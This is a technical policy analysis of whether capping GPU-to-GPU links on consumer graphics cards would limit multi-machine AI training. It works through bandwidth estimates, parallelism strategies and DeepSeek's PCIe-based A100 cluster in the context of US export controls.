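# Does capping the GPU links inside one machine limit training across many machines on consumer hardware?

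## Links inside a machine, links between machines, and what training sends over them

Developers train large AI models on many graphics processing units (GPUs) at once. A GPU is a chip that does thousands of arithmetic operations in parallel. Manufacturers first built GPUs to draw video game graphics, but the design also suits neural networks. Data-centre GPUs from Nvidia, the largest maker, such as the H100, H200 and B200, have fast direct links that join several chips in one machine. Nvidia's recent consumer cards for gaming PCs, such as the GeForce RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, lack those links.

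The United States restricts exports of data-centre GPUs to China but has mostly allowed exports of consumer GPUs. One idea in AI governance is to rely on the GPU links that consumer cards lack, or to tighten the limit further, so that nobody can combine these cards for a large training run. But a large run uses many machines, which exchange data over a network that a limit inside each machine does not affect. Whether such a limit still matters depends on what data training sends, how often, and over which connections.

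### Why the links of gaming cards became a policy question

Consumer GPUs are "largely exempt" from the US controls, according to *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The legal route is a licence exception in *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, a regulation of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls. The November 2024 text lets exporters ship advanced chips to China unless the chips are both "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter" and above a performance threshold. The exporter must notify BIS at least 25 days ahead. The notification must state the chip's total arithmetic performance and its performance relative to chip area, but not its link speed. It must also include a data sheet showing whether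 the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres or for consumers, according to BIS's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*.

*Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the first version of the controls, in 2022, as limiting processing power and setting a threshold for interconnect speed, on the assumption that AI capability came from raw power and from networking large numbers of chips. Since then, Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* has listed "bandwidth bottlenecking" and the sale of chips in fixed sets among possible ways to enforce export rules, though for AI chips in general and not for gaming cards. BIS has also asked for technical solutions that would exempt chips it otherwise controls. In reply, Future of Life Institute's *FLI response to Bureau of Industry and Security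 BIS request for comments* proposes a pilot programme. IAPS wants GPU makers to look for technical ways to differentiate consumer cards further from data-centre ones. A limit on links is an obvious candidate, since a game normally runs on one card and a gamer would hardly notice it.

The cards are attractive for AI work because they are cheap. According to IAPS, a high-end consumer GPU costs less than a tenth as much as a data-centre GPU and offers three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. According to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports*, Chinese AI companies cut off from data-centre chips had been using the RTX 5090D V2 until China stopped granting import permits for it on 15 May 2026. Nvidia had introduced this China-only card in August 2025 to comply with the US controls.

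Nvidia's need for a special version suggests that the exemption is narrower for the fastest card than for the rest of the range. Sellers in the United States have also become careful with that card. By October 2026, the retailer Micro Center required photo ID and a signed no-export pledge from anyone buying an RTX 5090 (Morales, 2026, *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge*).

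### What the cap removes and what it leaves

A node is one machine with its own processors, its own main memory and one or more GPUs. An intra-node link is any path that carries data between GPUs in the same node. There are three such paths:

- NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct link, which bypasses the rest of the machine.
- Peer-to-peer access (P2P) over PCIe. PCIe is the general-purpose bus that connects a graphics card to the machine, and with P2P one GPU reads or writes another GPU's memory across that bus without a copy through main memory.
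- Host-staged transfer, also over PCIe. The sending GPU's data goes into the machine's main memory, and from there to the receiving GPU.

The cap means no NVLink and no P2P inside a node. Host-staged transfer remains.

Recent GeForce cards ship without NVLink or P2P support. The RTX 3090 was the last to have an NVLink connector. According to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box*, the company's engineers said that the RTX 4090 does not support P2P. A reply in another thread there, *P2P issue using two RTX 5090 GPUs*, says the same of the whole RTX 50 series. Nvidia's drivers impose the P2P block, and modified drivers have removed it, including in *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a small language model on RTX 5090 cards.

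Capping the links between GPUs inside a machine doesn't change each card's arithmetic speed or memory, or the machine's network card. GeForce cards also lack GPUDirect RDMA, a feature that lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly, so with a stock driver, data bound for another machine goes through main memory first. This restriction is separate from the cap, though the two usually occur together.

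### How fast the links are

Network engineers quote speeds in bits per second, while GPU and bus makers mostly quote bytes. A byte is eight bits, so a 100-gigabit network carries 12.5 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Denneman points out in *Understanding Multi-GPU Topologies Within a Single Host* that vendors usually add the two directions together when they quote NVLink speeds. The 900 GB/s on an H100's specification sheet is therefore 450 GB/s each way, whereas the usual PCIe figure of 64 GB/s counts one direction only.

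All speeds in the table are one-way. The Ethernet speeds are line rates, and real traffic is slightly slower. The last column shows how long each link takes to send 4 GB, the size of 2 billion numbers at two bytes each.

| Link | GB/s, one way | Time to move 4 GB |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, B200 | 900 | 0.004 s |
| NVLink, H100 or H200 | 450 | 0.009 s |
| PCIe 5.0, 16 lanes, theoretical limit | 64 | 0.06 s |
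| PCIe 5.0 with P2P, measured on RTX 5090 | 56 | 0.07 s |
| PCIe 5.0 without P2P (the cap), measured on RTX 5090 | 31.5 | 0.13 s |
| Ethernet, 100 gigabits | 12.5 | 0.3 s |
| Ethernet, 25 gigabits | 3.1 | 1.3 s |
| Ethernet, 10 gigabits | 1.25 | 3.2 s |
| Ethernet, 1 gigabit | 0.125 | 32 s |

The two measured figures come from Luo and colleagues, who attribute the lower one to the two copies that every host-staged transfer needs, one into main memory and one out of it. Under the cap, data moves at about a fourteenth of the speed of an H100's NVLink, and at a little over half the speed of P2P when it flows one way. The gap with P2P widens when a card sends and receives at the same time, as it does in most of the exchanges that training requires. For both directions together, Luo and colleagues measured 32 GB/s without P2P and 111 GB/s with it. Each transfer also has a delay of 14.3 microseconds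 without P2P and 0.4 with it, which matters when messages are small and frequent.

Even under the cap, the path inside the machine is faster than any Ethernet link in the table. With both directions busy, a host-staged transfer moves about 16 GB/s each way. That is a little faster than 100-gigabit Ethernet, which moves 12.5 GB/s, and more than ten times as fast as 10-gigabit Ethernet.

These speeds are for one pair of cards with no other traffic. In a full node, the GPUs share bandwidth. Eight GPUs behind a single 100-gigabit port get about 1.6 GB/s each if they all send at once. Inside the machine, Denneman explains, PCIe traffic runs through the processor and other shared components, and in a server with two processors some of it must also cross the link between them. When all the GPUs take part in one operation, they wait for the slowest connection.

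### What one training step sends

A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Training repeats a single step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the GPU runs a batch of text through the layers in order. Each layer's output, called its activations, is the next layer's input, and the last layer produces a prediction. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradients, one number per parameter, which measure how a small change in each parameter would alter the prediction's error. Finally, an optimizer uses the gradients to update the parameters.

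On one GPU, all of this stays in the card's own memory. Data moves between GPUs when a developer splits the work across several, either to train faster or because the model doesn't fit on one card. The three standard ways to split the work put very different loads on the links.

**Data parallelism** gives each GPU, or group of GPUs, a complete copy of the model, called a replica. Each replica computes gradients on a different part of the batch. Before the update, the replicas combine their gradients so that they all make the same change and stay identical. The amount of data exchanged depends on the number of parameters, not on how much text each replica has read. A model with 2 billion parameters and two-byte gradients has 4 GB of gradients, as listed in the table. In the plain form, replicas exchange gradients once per step, so a larger batch means more computation per exchange. Replicas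 in the same node use intra-node links for the exchange, and replicas in different nodes use the network. Some optimizers, such as DiLoCo, reduce the traffic further by letting each replica take many steps on its own between exchanges.

Plain data parallelism only works if the model fits on one card. A sharded variant can train larger models because each GPU stores only a slice of the parameters, gradients and optimizer data, and fetches the missing parameters from the others as it reaches each layer. This saves memory but adds traffic, which is spread over the whole step.

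**Pipeline parallelism** places successive groups of layers, called stages, on different GPUs. Each GPU sends its activations to the GPU with the next stage, and in the backward pass the gradients with respect to those activations return the same way. Luo and colleagues describe the method as exchanging data only at the boundaries between stages. The size of a message depends on the length of the text and the width of the model. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens (word fragments) and a width of 2,048 numbers, at two bytes each, it is about 17 megabytes in each direction. A step with many sequences sends many such messages, but each goes only to a neighbouring GPU, and a GPU can work on one sequence while another is in transit. This makes the method fairly tolerant of slow links, and the boundary can lie inside a node or between two nodes. However, GPUs sit idle for part of each step, because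 the later stages have nothing to do at the start and the earlier ones run out of work before the end.

**Tensor parallelism** splits each layer across GPUs. Each GPU holds part of every large matrix and computes a partial result, and the GPUs must add up these results before the calculation can continue. A Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, usually needs two of these exchanges per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. A model with 28 layers therefore needs 112 exchanges for every batch or part-batch it processes. The GPUs have little other work to do while they wait, so both the speed of the link and the delay per message affect training speed. Developers normally keep tensor parallelism inside a node and run it over NVLink. The cap affects it more directly than the other two methods.

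### Adding up gradients across nodes

GPUs combine gradients with an all-reduce, which sums a set of numbers over all GPUs and gives each GPU the result. When nodes contain several GPUs, an efficient all-reduce works in two stages, first inside each node and then between nodes.

In a cluster of four nodes with eight GPUs each, the GPUs in each node first add their gradients together over the intra-node links, so that each GPU ends up with the node's total for one eighth of the parameters. Each GPU then exchanges its eighth over the network with its three counterparts in the other nodes, and they add those up, so each eighth is now the sum over all 32 GPUs. Finally, the GPUs in each node copy the seven eighths they lack from one another over the intra-node links. This reduces network traffic because each node contributes one summed set of gradients to the exchange instead of eight separate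 ones. Communication libraries may instead connect all the GPUs in a ring that enters and leaves each node once, which puts a similar load on the network. Engineers usually report the speed of an all-reduce as bus bandwidth, a figure in GB/s normalised to compare clusters with different numbers of GPUs.

The cap slows the summing inside the node and the final copy, but not the exchange between nodes. If the network stage takes three seconds and the work inside the nodes takes a third of a second, removing the cap could save at most that third of a second, a tenth of the total. With a much faster network, the work inside the nodes could take longer than the network stage. A node with a single GPU has no internal summing to do, so the cap does not affect it.

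### Three possible limits

A cluster of consumer cards can therefore be limited by the intra-node link, the network or GPU memory. If either the intra-node link or the network is slow, GPUs wait for data. A common measure of efficiency is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of a GPU's peak arithmetic speed that training uses. Low MFU alone does not identify the cause, so the informative comparisons change one link and keep the other the same.

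Memory determines whether the model fits on a card at all. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB, against 141 GB on an H200. At two bytes each, the parameters of a 16-billion-parameter model would fill the RTX 5090, leaving no room for gradients, activations or optimizer data. A developer training a model of that size on these cards has to split it across several of them, and the method of splitting affects how much the cap slows training. Pipeline stages need only modest bandwidth between cards. If the model also needs sharding or tensor parallelism, traffic inside the node grows, so too little memory per card can lead to a bandwidth shortage.

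## A worked estimate for machines with eight consumer cards

This rough calculation compares the sizes of the three limits. The cluster is hypothetical, and all its figures are estimates except for a few measured link speeds. It trains a language model with 3 billion parameters, 28 layers and a width of 3,072. Each node has eight cards with 32 GB of memory each. Each card sustains 100 trillion floating-point operations per second (100 TFLOP/s), a little under half the RTX 5090's peak for 16-bit arithmetic.

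Every training step uses 4 million tokens. Developers used batches of that size for GPT-3 and Falcon-180B, according to *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends.

### Computing time and gradient traffic

Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. One step therefore takes 6 × 3 billion × 4 million = 7.2 × 10^16 FLOP. A node does 8 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so a cluster of m nodes computes for 90/m seconds per step.

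At two bytes each, the gradients total 6 GB. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) derives the least traffic an all-reduce can require. Adding up one number across N participants takes at least N − 1 messages, and sending the result to the other participants takes another N − 1. That averages 2(N − 1)/N messages per participant, or nearly two when N is large. Each node therefore sends and receives about 12 GB per step, which takes 9.6 seconds on a 10-gigabit network, 3.8 seconds at 25 gigabits and 1.0 second at 100 gigabits.

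Even at this modest size, plain data parallelism needs more memory than one card has. With Adam, the standard optimizer, training takes about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the 16-bit parameter, two for its gradient, and twelve for optimizer data (a 32-bit copy of the parameter and two running averages). For 3 billion parameters, that is 48 GB. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a way to reduce this without adding traffic. Halfway through the all-reduce, each card has the finished sum for only one slice of the gradients. It updates that slice of the model, and the second half of the all-reduce distributes the new parameters instead of the gradients. Each card then stores only an eighth of the optimizer data, which lowers the total to 16.5 GB per card.

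### The break-even number of nodes

Adding nodes shortens the computing but not the exchange. For a model with P parameters, a batch of B tokens, a node speed of S and a network speed of W bytes per second, computing takes 6PB/(mS) seconds and the exchange takes 4P/W. The two are equal when

m = 1.5 × B × W / S

This gives about 9 nodes at 10 gigabits, 23 at 25 gigabits and 94 at 100 gigabits, or roughly 75, 190 and 750 cards. (Using the exact factor 2(N − 1)/N instead of 2 adds one node to each.)

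If the cards compute and communicate in turn, they sit idle half the time at break-even. The break-even number of nodes also limits the cluster's useful speed. At 10 gigabits, a large cluster needs about 9.6 seconds for the exchange however many nodes a developer adds, so it never does more work than about nine fully busy nodes. Without overlap, keeping the cards busy 90% of the time allows at most 2 nodes at 10 gigabits, 3 at 25 and 11 at 100.

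The break-even point does not depend on P, the number of parameters. A 10-billion-parameter model needs 3.3 times as much computing per step and sends 3.3 times as many gradients, so it also breaks even at nine nodes, though each step takes longer. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, from the guide *How To Scale Your Model* by researchers at Google DeepMind, derives a rule of the same form for Google's own chips that depends only on tokens per step, chip speed and bandwidth.

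The number of cards per machine also doesn't affect the total needed to break even. On a 10-gigabit network, that total is 75 cards with either eight cards per machine or one, because every machine sends the same 12 GB through its own port.

Tokens per step do matter, but a developer can't raise them freely because very large batches waste computation. Epoch AI quotes a fitted rule that puts the largest useful batch at 17.75 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of tokens in the whole training run. Under that rule, 4 million tokens per step suits a run of about 245 billion tokens. A run of 60 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, supports only 2.1 million per step, which lowers the break-evens to about 5, 12 and 48 nodes. Faster cards also lower the break-evens, which all halve at 200 TFLOP/s per card.

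#### Overlapping the exchange with computing

The cards could also send gradients while they compute. With perfect overlap, a step takes as long as the slower of the two, so a cluster at break-even would lose no time. But gradients only become available during the backward pass, which is two thirds of the computation, so How To Scale Your Model compares the exchange with the backward pass alone. This replaces the 1.5 in the formula with 1, and the exchange then adds no time up to about 6, 16 and 62 nodes.

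Ordinary software achieves less overlap between computation and the exchange of gradients. A card usually splits its share of the batch into small portions called micro-batches, processes them in turn, adds up their gradients and exchanges the total at the end. Only the last micro-batch then overlaps with the exchange, as Lamy-Poirier (2021) points out in *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism*. With nine nodes, each card gets about 14 sequences of 4,096 tokens. If it processes one sequence at a time, the exchange takes nearly nine seconds and only about half a second of it overlaps with computation. Lamy-Poirier's alternative runs all the micro-batches through one layer before starting the next, which spreads the exchange over most of the backward pass. This needs more memory for activations in plain data parallelism, and it doesn't combine well with an ordinary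 pipeline.

#### Splitting each replica over two nodes

A developer can also reduce the exchange itself by splitting each replica into a two-stage pipeline across two nodes. Each node then holds half the parameters and sends half the gradients, so the break-even doubles to about 19 nodes at 10 gigabits per second. For this model, the pipeline adds about 0.55 GB/s of traffic each way, a little under half of the 1.25 GB/s that a 10-gigabit port can carry. With 13 sequences per pipeline, the cards would also be idle about 7% of the time while the pipeline fills and drains.

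Slow links delay larger models less, because computation grows faster with model size than activations do. Lamy-Poirier calculated that, with pipelines, a trillion-parameter model would train only about 4% slower over Ethernet at 25 gigabits per second per GPU than over a much faster network. That calculation assumed NVLink inside each node, so it doesn't measure the cap's effect.

### What the cap adds

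Standard software still works under the cap, but communication between GPUs is slower. NCCL, Nvidia's library for that communication, can switch to host-staged transfers when P2P is unavailable, according to *Demystifying NCCL* (2025). On a node with eight RTX 5090 cards, Luo and colleagues measured an all-reduce bus bandwidth of 14.75 GB/s without P2P and 27.34 GB/s with it.

Bus bandwidth already includes the factor 2(N − 1)/N, as a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?* explains, and this factor is 1.75 for eight cards. To combine 6 GB of gradients inside the node, each card must therefore move 10.5 GB, which takes 0.71 seconds under the cap and 0.38 seconds with P2P.

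The difference of a third of a second per step is small compared with 9.6 seconds on a 10-gigabit network. The intra-node stage takes longer than the network stage only when the network is faster than about 135 gigabits per second, which is beyond ordinary 100-gigabit Ethernet. If the two stages run one after the other, the shorter one still adds time, and the break-even changes as follows.

| Network | Network stage | Break-even, network alone | Break-even with P2P | Break-even under the cap |
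|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits | 9.6 s | 9.4 nodes | 9.0 nodes | 8.7 nodes |
| 25 gigabits | 3.8 s | 23 nodes | 21 nodes | 20 nodes |
| 100 gigabits | 1.0 s | 94 nodes | 67 nodes | 54 nodes |

On a 10-gigabit network, the cap barely matters. At 100 gigabits, it lowers the break-even by a fifth compared with P2P, a real loss but hardly enough to prevent a training run. Software can recover part of this loss by summing one block of gradients inside the node while the previous block crosses the network. It probably can't recover all of it, because both kinds of traffic use the same PCIe connections and main memory.

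Putting only one card in each machine avoids the loss. The break-even at 100 gigabits is then 750 cards, compared with about 430 in capped eight-card nodes. The model still fits because the cards can spread the optimizer data across the cluster. This setup needs 750 machines and 750 fast network ports.

These network times optimistically assume that data moves at the full rated speed. Luo and colleagues connected three nodes with a 400-gigabit network, and without GPUDirect RDMA the bus bandwidth across all 24 cards was 8.87 GB/s. At that speed, exchanging 6 GB of gradients takes 1.3 seconds, compared with 0.9 seconds for the capped intra-node stage plus a network stage at the rated speed. A slower network lowers the break-even and makes the cap a smaller part of the total time.

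### Tensor parallelism and pipelines inside the node

The cap slows tensor parallelism much more. While computing, a node processes about 44,400 tokens per second. With tensor parallelism over its eight cards, each token needs four exchanges of 3,072 numbers, or 6,144 bytes, in each of the 28 layers. After applying the factor of 1.75, each card has to move about 1.2 MB per token, or 53 GB per second of computing.

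At 14.75 GB/s, that takes 3.6 seconds. The cards have to wait for these results, so eight of them would do the work of 1.7. P2P would shorten the wait to 2.0 seconds, and the eight cards would then do the work of 2.7. The same traffic would take about an eighth of a second over an H100's NVLink. Removing only the driver's block on P2P would not make tensor parallelism practical for this model. Wider models spend a smaller share of their time waiting, because computing grows with the square of the width and this traffic grows only in proportion to it. At GPT-3's width of 12,288, the wait under the cap would be about 0.9 seconds per second of computing, but a model that size is far too large for one of these nodes.

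A pipeline needs far less bandwidth. Only 6,144 bytes per token cross each boundary in each direction, or 0.27 GB/s. A card in the middle of the pipeline has two boundaries, so it receives about 0.55 GB/s and sends as much. The capped path can move about 16 GB/s each way.

The pipeline also removes the need to sum gradients within a node. With eight stages, each card in a node holds different layers, so it exchanges gradients only with the cards that hold the same layers in other nodes. The network traffic per node stays at 12 GB.

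The pipeline leaves cards idle for part of each step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give the idle share as (p − 1)/(p − 1 + k), where p is the number of stages and k is the number of micro-batches. In a ten-node cluster, each node gets about 98 sequences per step. With eight stages and one sequence per micro-batch, the idle share is 7/105, or 6.7%. This adds 0.64 seconds to 9 seconds of computing, only slightly less than the 0.71 seconds that summing gradients takes under the cap. At this batch size, a developer would gain little from choosing one layout over the other.

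### Synchronising every 100 steps

The balance changes if the nodes exchange their updates only once every 100 steps. Each node then sends an average of 0.12 GB per step instead of 12 GB, which takes about 0.1 seconds at 10 gigabits per second and about a second at 1 gigabit per second. Synchronising this rarely can make the model worse, which this estimate doesn't account for.

If each card in a node has its own replica, the cards still combine their gradients at every step, so the 0.71 seconds remain. On a 10-gigabit network, this stage now takes seven times as long as the network's share, so the capped links account for most of the communication time.

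Whether the cap matters depends on how many tokens each node processes per step. Computing takes as long as the capped exchange at about 32,000 tokens per node, or roughly one 4,096-token sequence per card. This token count doesn't depend on model size either. If ten nodes share the 4 million tokens, each computes for 9 seconds per step, and P2P would speed up the run by less than 4%. If a hundred nodes share them, each processes 40,000 tokens in 0.9 seconds. The capped exchange then takes 44% of the step, and P2P would make training about a quarter faster.

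This is the worst case so far for a developer with capped cards, but a different layout largely solves the problem. If each node runs two four-stage pipelines instead of eight separate replicas, each card holds a quarter of the model and shares gradients with only one other card. Each card then sends 1.5 GB per step inside the node instead of 10.5 GB, and the smaller transfer takes 0.10 seconds.

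With only five sequences per pipeline, though, an ordinary schedule would leave the cards idle 38% of the time. Interleaving reduces this by giving each card seven single layers spaced four apart instead of seven consecutive ones. Work then reaches the last card sooner, and every sequence passes through the four cards seven times. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula for this schedule, the idle share falls to 3/(3 + 7 × 5), or 8%. Traffic between stages rises to about 1.9 GB/s in each direction per card, still well within the capped path's capacity. The table leaves out the network's share, which is the same for each layout.

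| Layout inside each of 100 nodes | Computing and pipeline idle time | Exchange inside the node | Step time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight replicas, under the cap | 0.90 s | 0.71 s | 1.6 s |
| Eight replicas, with P2P | 0.90 s | 0.38 s | 1.3 s |
| Two interleaved pipelines, under the cap | 0.98 s | 0.10–0.22 s | 1.1–1.2 s |

The upper figures in the last row apply if none of the traffic between stages overlaps with computing. On these numbers, the better layout under the cap narrowly beats the simpler layout with P2P. However, the calculation treats all layers as taking the same time, while a real model's output layer takes longer and unbalances the pipeline.

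A simpler solution works if the model is small enough for every card to hold its own complete training state. The cards inside a node can then also synchronise every 100 steps, which leaves almost no traffic on either kind of link. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 32 GB card can hold the training state for at most 2 billion parameters, and the actual limit is lower because activations also need memory.

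### How large a model fits in a node

The eight cards have 256 GB of memory in total. At 16 bytes per parameter, they can hold the training state of at most 16 billion parameters, with no room left for activations. How To Scale Your Model counts only 10 bytes per parameter, because it leaves out the gradients and keeps no separate 32-bit copy of the parameters. That would raise the limit to about 26 billion.

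Between 2 and 16 billion parameters, the way to split the model depends on its size. Splitting only the optimizer data across the cards, as in the 3-billion-parameter case, reduces memory use to 5.5 bytes per parameter on each card and works up to about 5.8 billion parameters. For larger models, the cards must also divide the parameters and gradients, using either a pipeline or fully sharded data parallelism.

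Full sharding is sensitive to the cap because, as Lamy-Poirier notes, it increases traffic by half and repeats the whole exchange for every micro-batch. By the same arithmetic as before, each card needs about 5,900 tokens per micro-batch under the cap for computing to take as long as the exchange, compared with 3,200 with P2P. With one 4,096-token sequence at a time, the exchange would take 1.45 times as long as the computing under the cap and 0.8 times as long with P2P. Good software could overlap nearly all of the P2P exchange with computing, so the cap could make such a run take up to 45% longer.

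Larger micro-batches would help, but a large model leaves little memory for them. The training state of Llama 2 13B, for example, takes 208 GB, which leaves 6 GB per card for everything else. The model has 40 layers and a width of 5,120, so under full sharding each sequence of 4,096 tokens would need 1.7 GB on its card just to store the output of every layer. Storing only these outputs means recomputing the other activations in the backward pass, which adds a third more computation according to Lamy-Poirier. An eight-stage pipeline with eight sequences in progress would need about as much memory for stored outputs on its fullest card, but the parameters would stay on their cards and the capped links would carry little traffic.

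The 16-billion-parameter limit applies to a replica that has to fit in one node. Splitting the replica into a pipeline across two nodes doubles the limit to 32 billion. At that size, traffic between the nodes would be about 0.1 GB/s each way, less than a tenth of what 10-gigabit Ethernet can carry.

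## DeepSeek's clusters with missing or reduced NVLink

The closest large-scale tests of weak links inside a machine come from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that has trained language models on two clusters of Nvidia GPUs with limited NVLink. The older cluster, Fire-Flyer 2, began with no NVLink. The newer one uses H800s, a version of the H100 with slower NVLink that Nvidia made for export to China. Both clusters have faster networks and more memory per card than a typical group of gaming PCs, so their results apply only partly to consumer hardware.

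### Fire-Flyer 2: 10,000 A100s on PCIe

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi et al., 2024) describes a cluster of 10,000 A100s, the generation before the H100, that DeepSeek built in 2021. Nvidia's own A100 server, the DGX-A100, joins eight of the chips by NVLink at 600 GB/s, counting both directions. DeepSeek instead bought the A100 as a plug-in PCIe card. Many popular models of the time had fewer than a billion parameters and needed little memory, so the cheaper card seemed sufficient.

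Each of the roughly 1,250 nodes has eight 40 GB cards, two 32-core AMD processors and 512 GB of main memory. The eight cards share one 200-gigabit network card, whereas a DGX-A100 has nine. The nodes are connected by InfiniBand, a fast network common in supercomputers. To save money, DeepSeek divided the network into two zones of about 600 nodes each, with only a few links between them, and its scheduler allows at most one job at a time to span both. This design uses 122 switches. An and colleagues calculate that a DGX cluster of the same size would need 1,320 switches and cost about twice as much in total.

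An A100 supports P2P over PCIe even without NVLink, so this hardware was less restricted than a capped consumer node. But DeepSeek's software for combining gradients did not use P2P between GPUs. It copied everything through main memory, which the cap still allows.

### Summing gradients in main memory

DeepSeek wrote that software because NCCL, Nvidia's standard library, ran poorly on these nodes. In an all-reduce test with 186 MiB of data on 16 to 1,440 GPUs, NCCL reached only 1.6 to 4.8 GB/s between nodes, although the network card can carry 25 GB/s. An and colleagues attribute this partly to NCCL's ring, which sends each piece of data over every card's PCIe connection nearly twice, when PCIe bandwidth was already scarce. They also point to the AMD processors, which lacked a feature that speeds up direct transfers between a GPU and the network card. This limited those transfers to about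 9 GB/s, however the GPUs were linked to each other.

DeepSeek's replacement, HFReduce, works as follows:

1. Each GPU copies its gradients to main memory in chunks, while it continues computing.
2. When all eight versions of a chunk have arrived, the processor adds them up.
3. The nodes combine their sums over the network. They form a tree in which each node adds what it receives to its own sum and passes the result on. The finished total then travels back through the tree.
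4. Each node copies the total from main memory to its eight GPUs.

Each GPU sends its gradients once and receives the total once, which takes about half the PCIe traffic of NCCL's ring. The CPU adds the gradients, whereas NCCL adds them on the GPUs, using arithmetic units that training needs.

In the same test, HFReduce reached 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s. Main memory speed sets its theoretical limit. A node has to read or write main memory 24 times for every byte of gradients, so a practical memory speed of 320 GB/s allows at most 13.3 GB/s. HFReduce is slower than that partly because two of the eight cards share one connection to the processor.

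The method suits capped consumer cards because it needs neither P2P nor, for the network, GPUDirect RDMA, since the network card reads the sums from main memory. One optimisation wouldn't work on these cards because it relies on a copying library built on GPUDirect RDMA. Without that optimisation, the 24 memory operations become 30 and the theoretical limit falls to 10.7 GB/s, which is still more than DeepSeek achieved in practice.

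At HFReduce's measured speeds, combining the 6 GB of gradients from the 3-billion-parameter model in the worked estimate would take 0.7 to 1.0 seconds, including the work inside the nodes. With NCCL on Luo and colleagues' capped RTX 5090 nodes, it takes 1.3 seconds, even though their network was twice as fast as DeepSeek's. The machines differ too much for a precise comparison, but better software could probably recover some of the speed lost to the cap.

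### How well training scaled

An and colleagues report how efficiency changed as they added GPUs. For the first two models in the table, they kept the work per GPU constant. For the other two, they kept the total batch size constant, which is a harder test because each GPU does less work between exchanges as more are added.

| Model | GPUs | Step time | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (image recognition) | 32 to 512 | – | 88% |
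| GPT2-medium, fully sharded | 16 to 128 | – | 95% |
| LLaMA-13B | 64 to 512 | 64.1 s to 9.7 s | 82% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 40 to 320 | 79.6 s to 10.7 s | 93% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 40 to 640 | 79.6 s to 6.5 s | 76% |

An and colleagues report 91% efficiency for LLaMA-13B, but their step times give 82%. Training VGG16 took half as long with HFReduce as with NCCL.

The LLaMA-13B times also give a rough estimate of MFU. Each step processed 4,096 sequences of 2,048 tokens, which took about 6.5 × 10^17 FLOP. Each GPU therefore averaged about 159 TFLOP/s with 64 GPUs and 131 TFLOP/s with 512. An A100's peak for 16-bit arithmetic is 312 TFLOP/s, so MFU was about 51% with 64 GPUs and 42% with 512.

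Most of the decline in efficiency comes from idle time and gradient exchange, which both depend on the layout. DeepSeek split the model into four pipeline stages and assigned the eight GPUs in each node to eight different replicas, so every pipeline ran across four nodes. With 512 GPUs, each pipeline gets 32 sequences per step. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, its GPUs are idle about 9% of the time, compared with 1% on 64 GPUs. Each node also has to exchange gradients for a quarter of the model. At two bytes per gradient, that is 6.5 GB, which takes 0.8 to 1.0 seconds at HFReduce's speeds.

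An and colleagues also claim that the cluster achieves 80% of the performance of a DGX-A100 for less than 60% of the power. This comparison gives little information about the effect of the missing links, because the performance figure appears to come from a matrix multiplication benchmark, which measures the arithmetic speed of each GPU, not communication between GPUs. In that benchmark, a PCIe card reached 220 TFLOP/s and the DGX version of the chip reached 263. The power figures, 2,500 watts per node against 4,200, are averages from training ResNet, a small image model. An and colleagues do not report training the same language model on both systems.

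### Why DeepSeek added NVLink bridges

DeepSeek had left room in the nodes for NVLink bridges, small connectors that each join two neighbouring cards. It installed them when it began working on large language models. A bridge gives a pair of cards 300 GB/s in each direction, but the four pairs in a node still communicate with each other over PCIe.

DeepSeek at first left out NVLink to save money and keep the cluster stable, and HFReduce was fast enough for its models at the time. An and colleagues say DeepSeek later added NVLink bridges to support tensor parallelism, which is also the method that the cap slows most in the worked estimate. Even with the bridges, only two cards can split a layer at full NVLink speed.

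The bridges also made gradient exchange faster. With them, the two cards in a pair add their gradients together first, which halves the data sent to main memory. This raised the speed of HFReduce to more than 10 GB/s, at least 23% above the best speed without bridges. Because the GPUs and the network stayed the same, this comparison isolates the effect of the missing link better than any other result from the cluster.

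The gain is much smaller for a whole training run. An and colleagues don't state whether the LLaMA-13B run used the bridges, but in that layout the bridges could only have sped up the gradient exchange. At 10 GB/s, the exchange takes 0.65 seconds instead of 0.8 to 1.0, which saves 2 to 4% of a 9.7-second step.

The NVLink bridges also introduced faults, which made up 43% of the GPU errors that DeepSeek recorded over a year. For its next generation of nodes, DeepSeek planned one network card per GPU instead of one for every eight, because training the models it had in mind involves sending a lot of data between nodes.

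### The link threshold of 2022 and its removal

US export controls led to the H800. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) restricted exports to China of chips that had both a total transfer rate of at least 600 GB/s, across all inputs and outputs except those to memory, and a performance score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits, so a chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800.

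Because the rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the links alone. It did this with the A800 and H800, which are based on the A100 and H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H800's NVLink runs at 400 GB/s instead of 900. Its PCIe connection adds about 128 GB/s, for a total of 528 GB/s, just under the threshold. Nvidia also reduced the chip's speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations but hardly for training language models.

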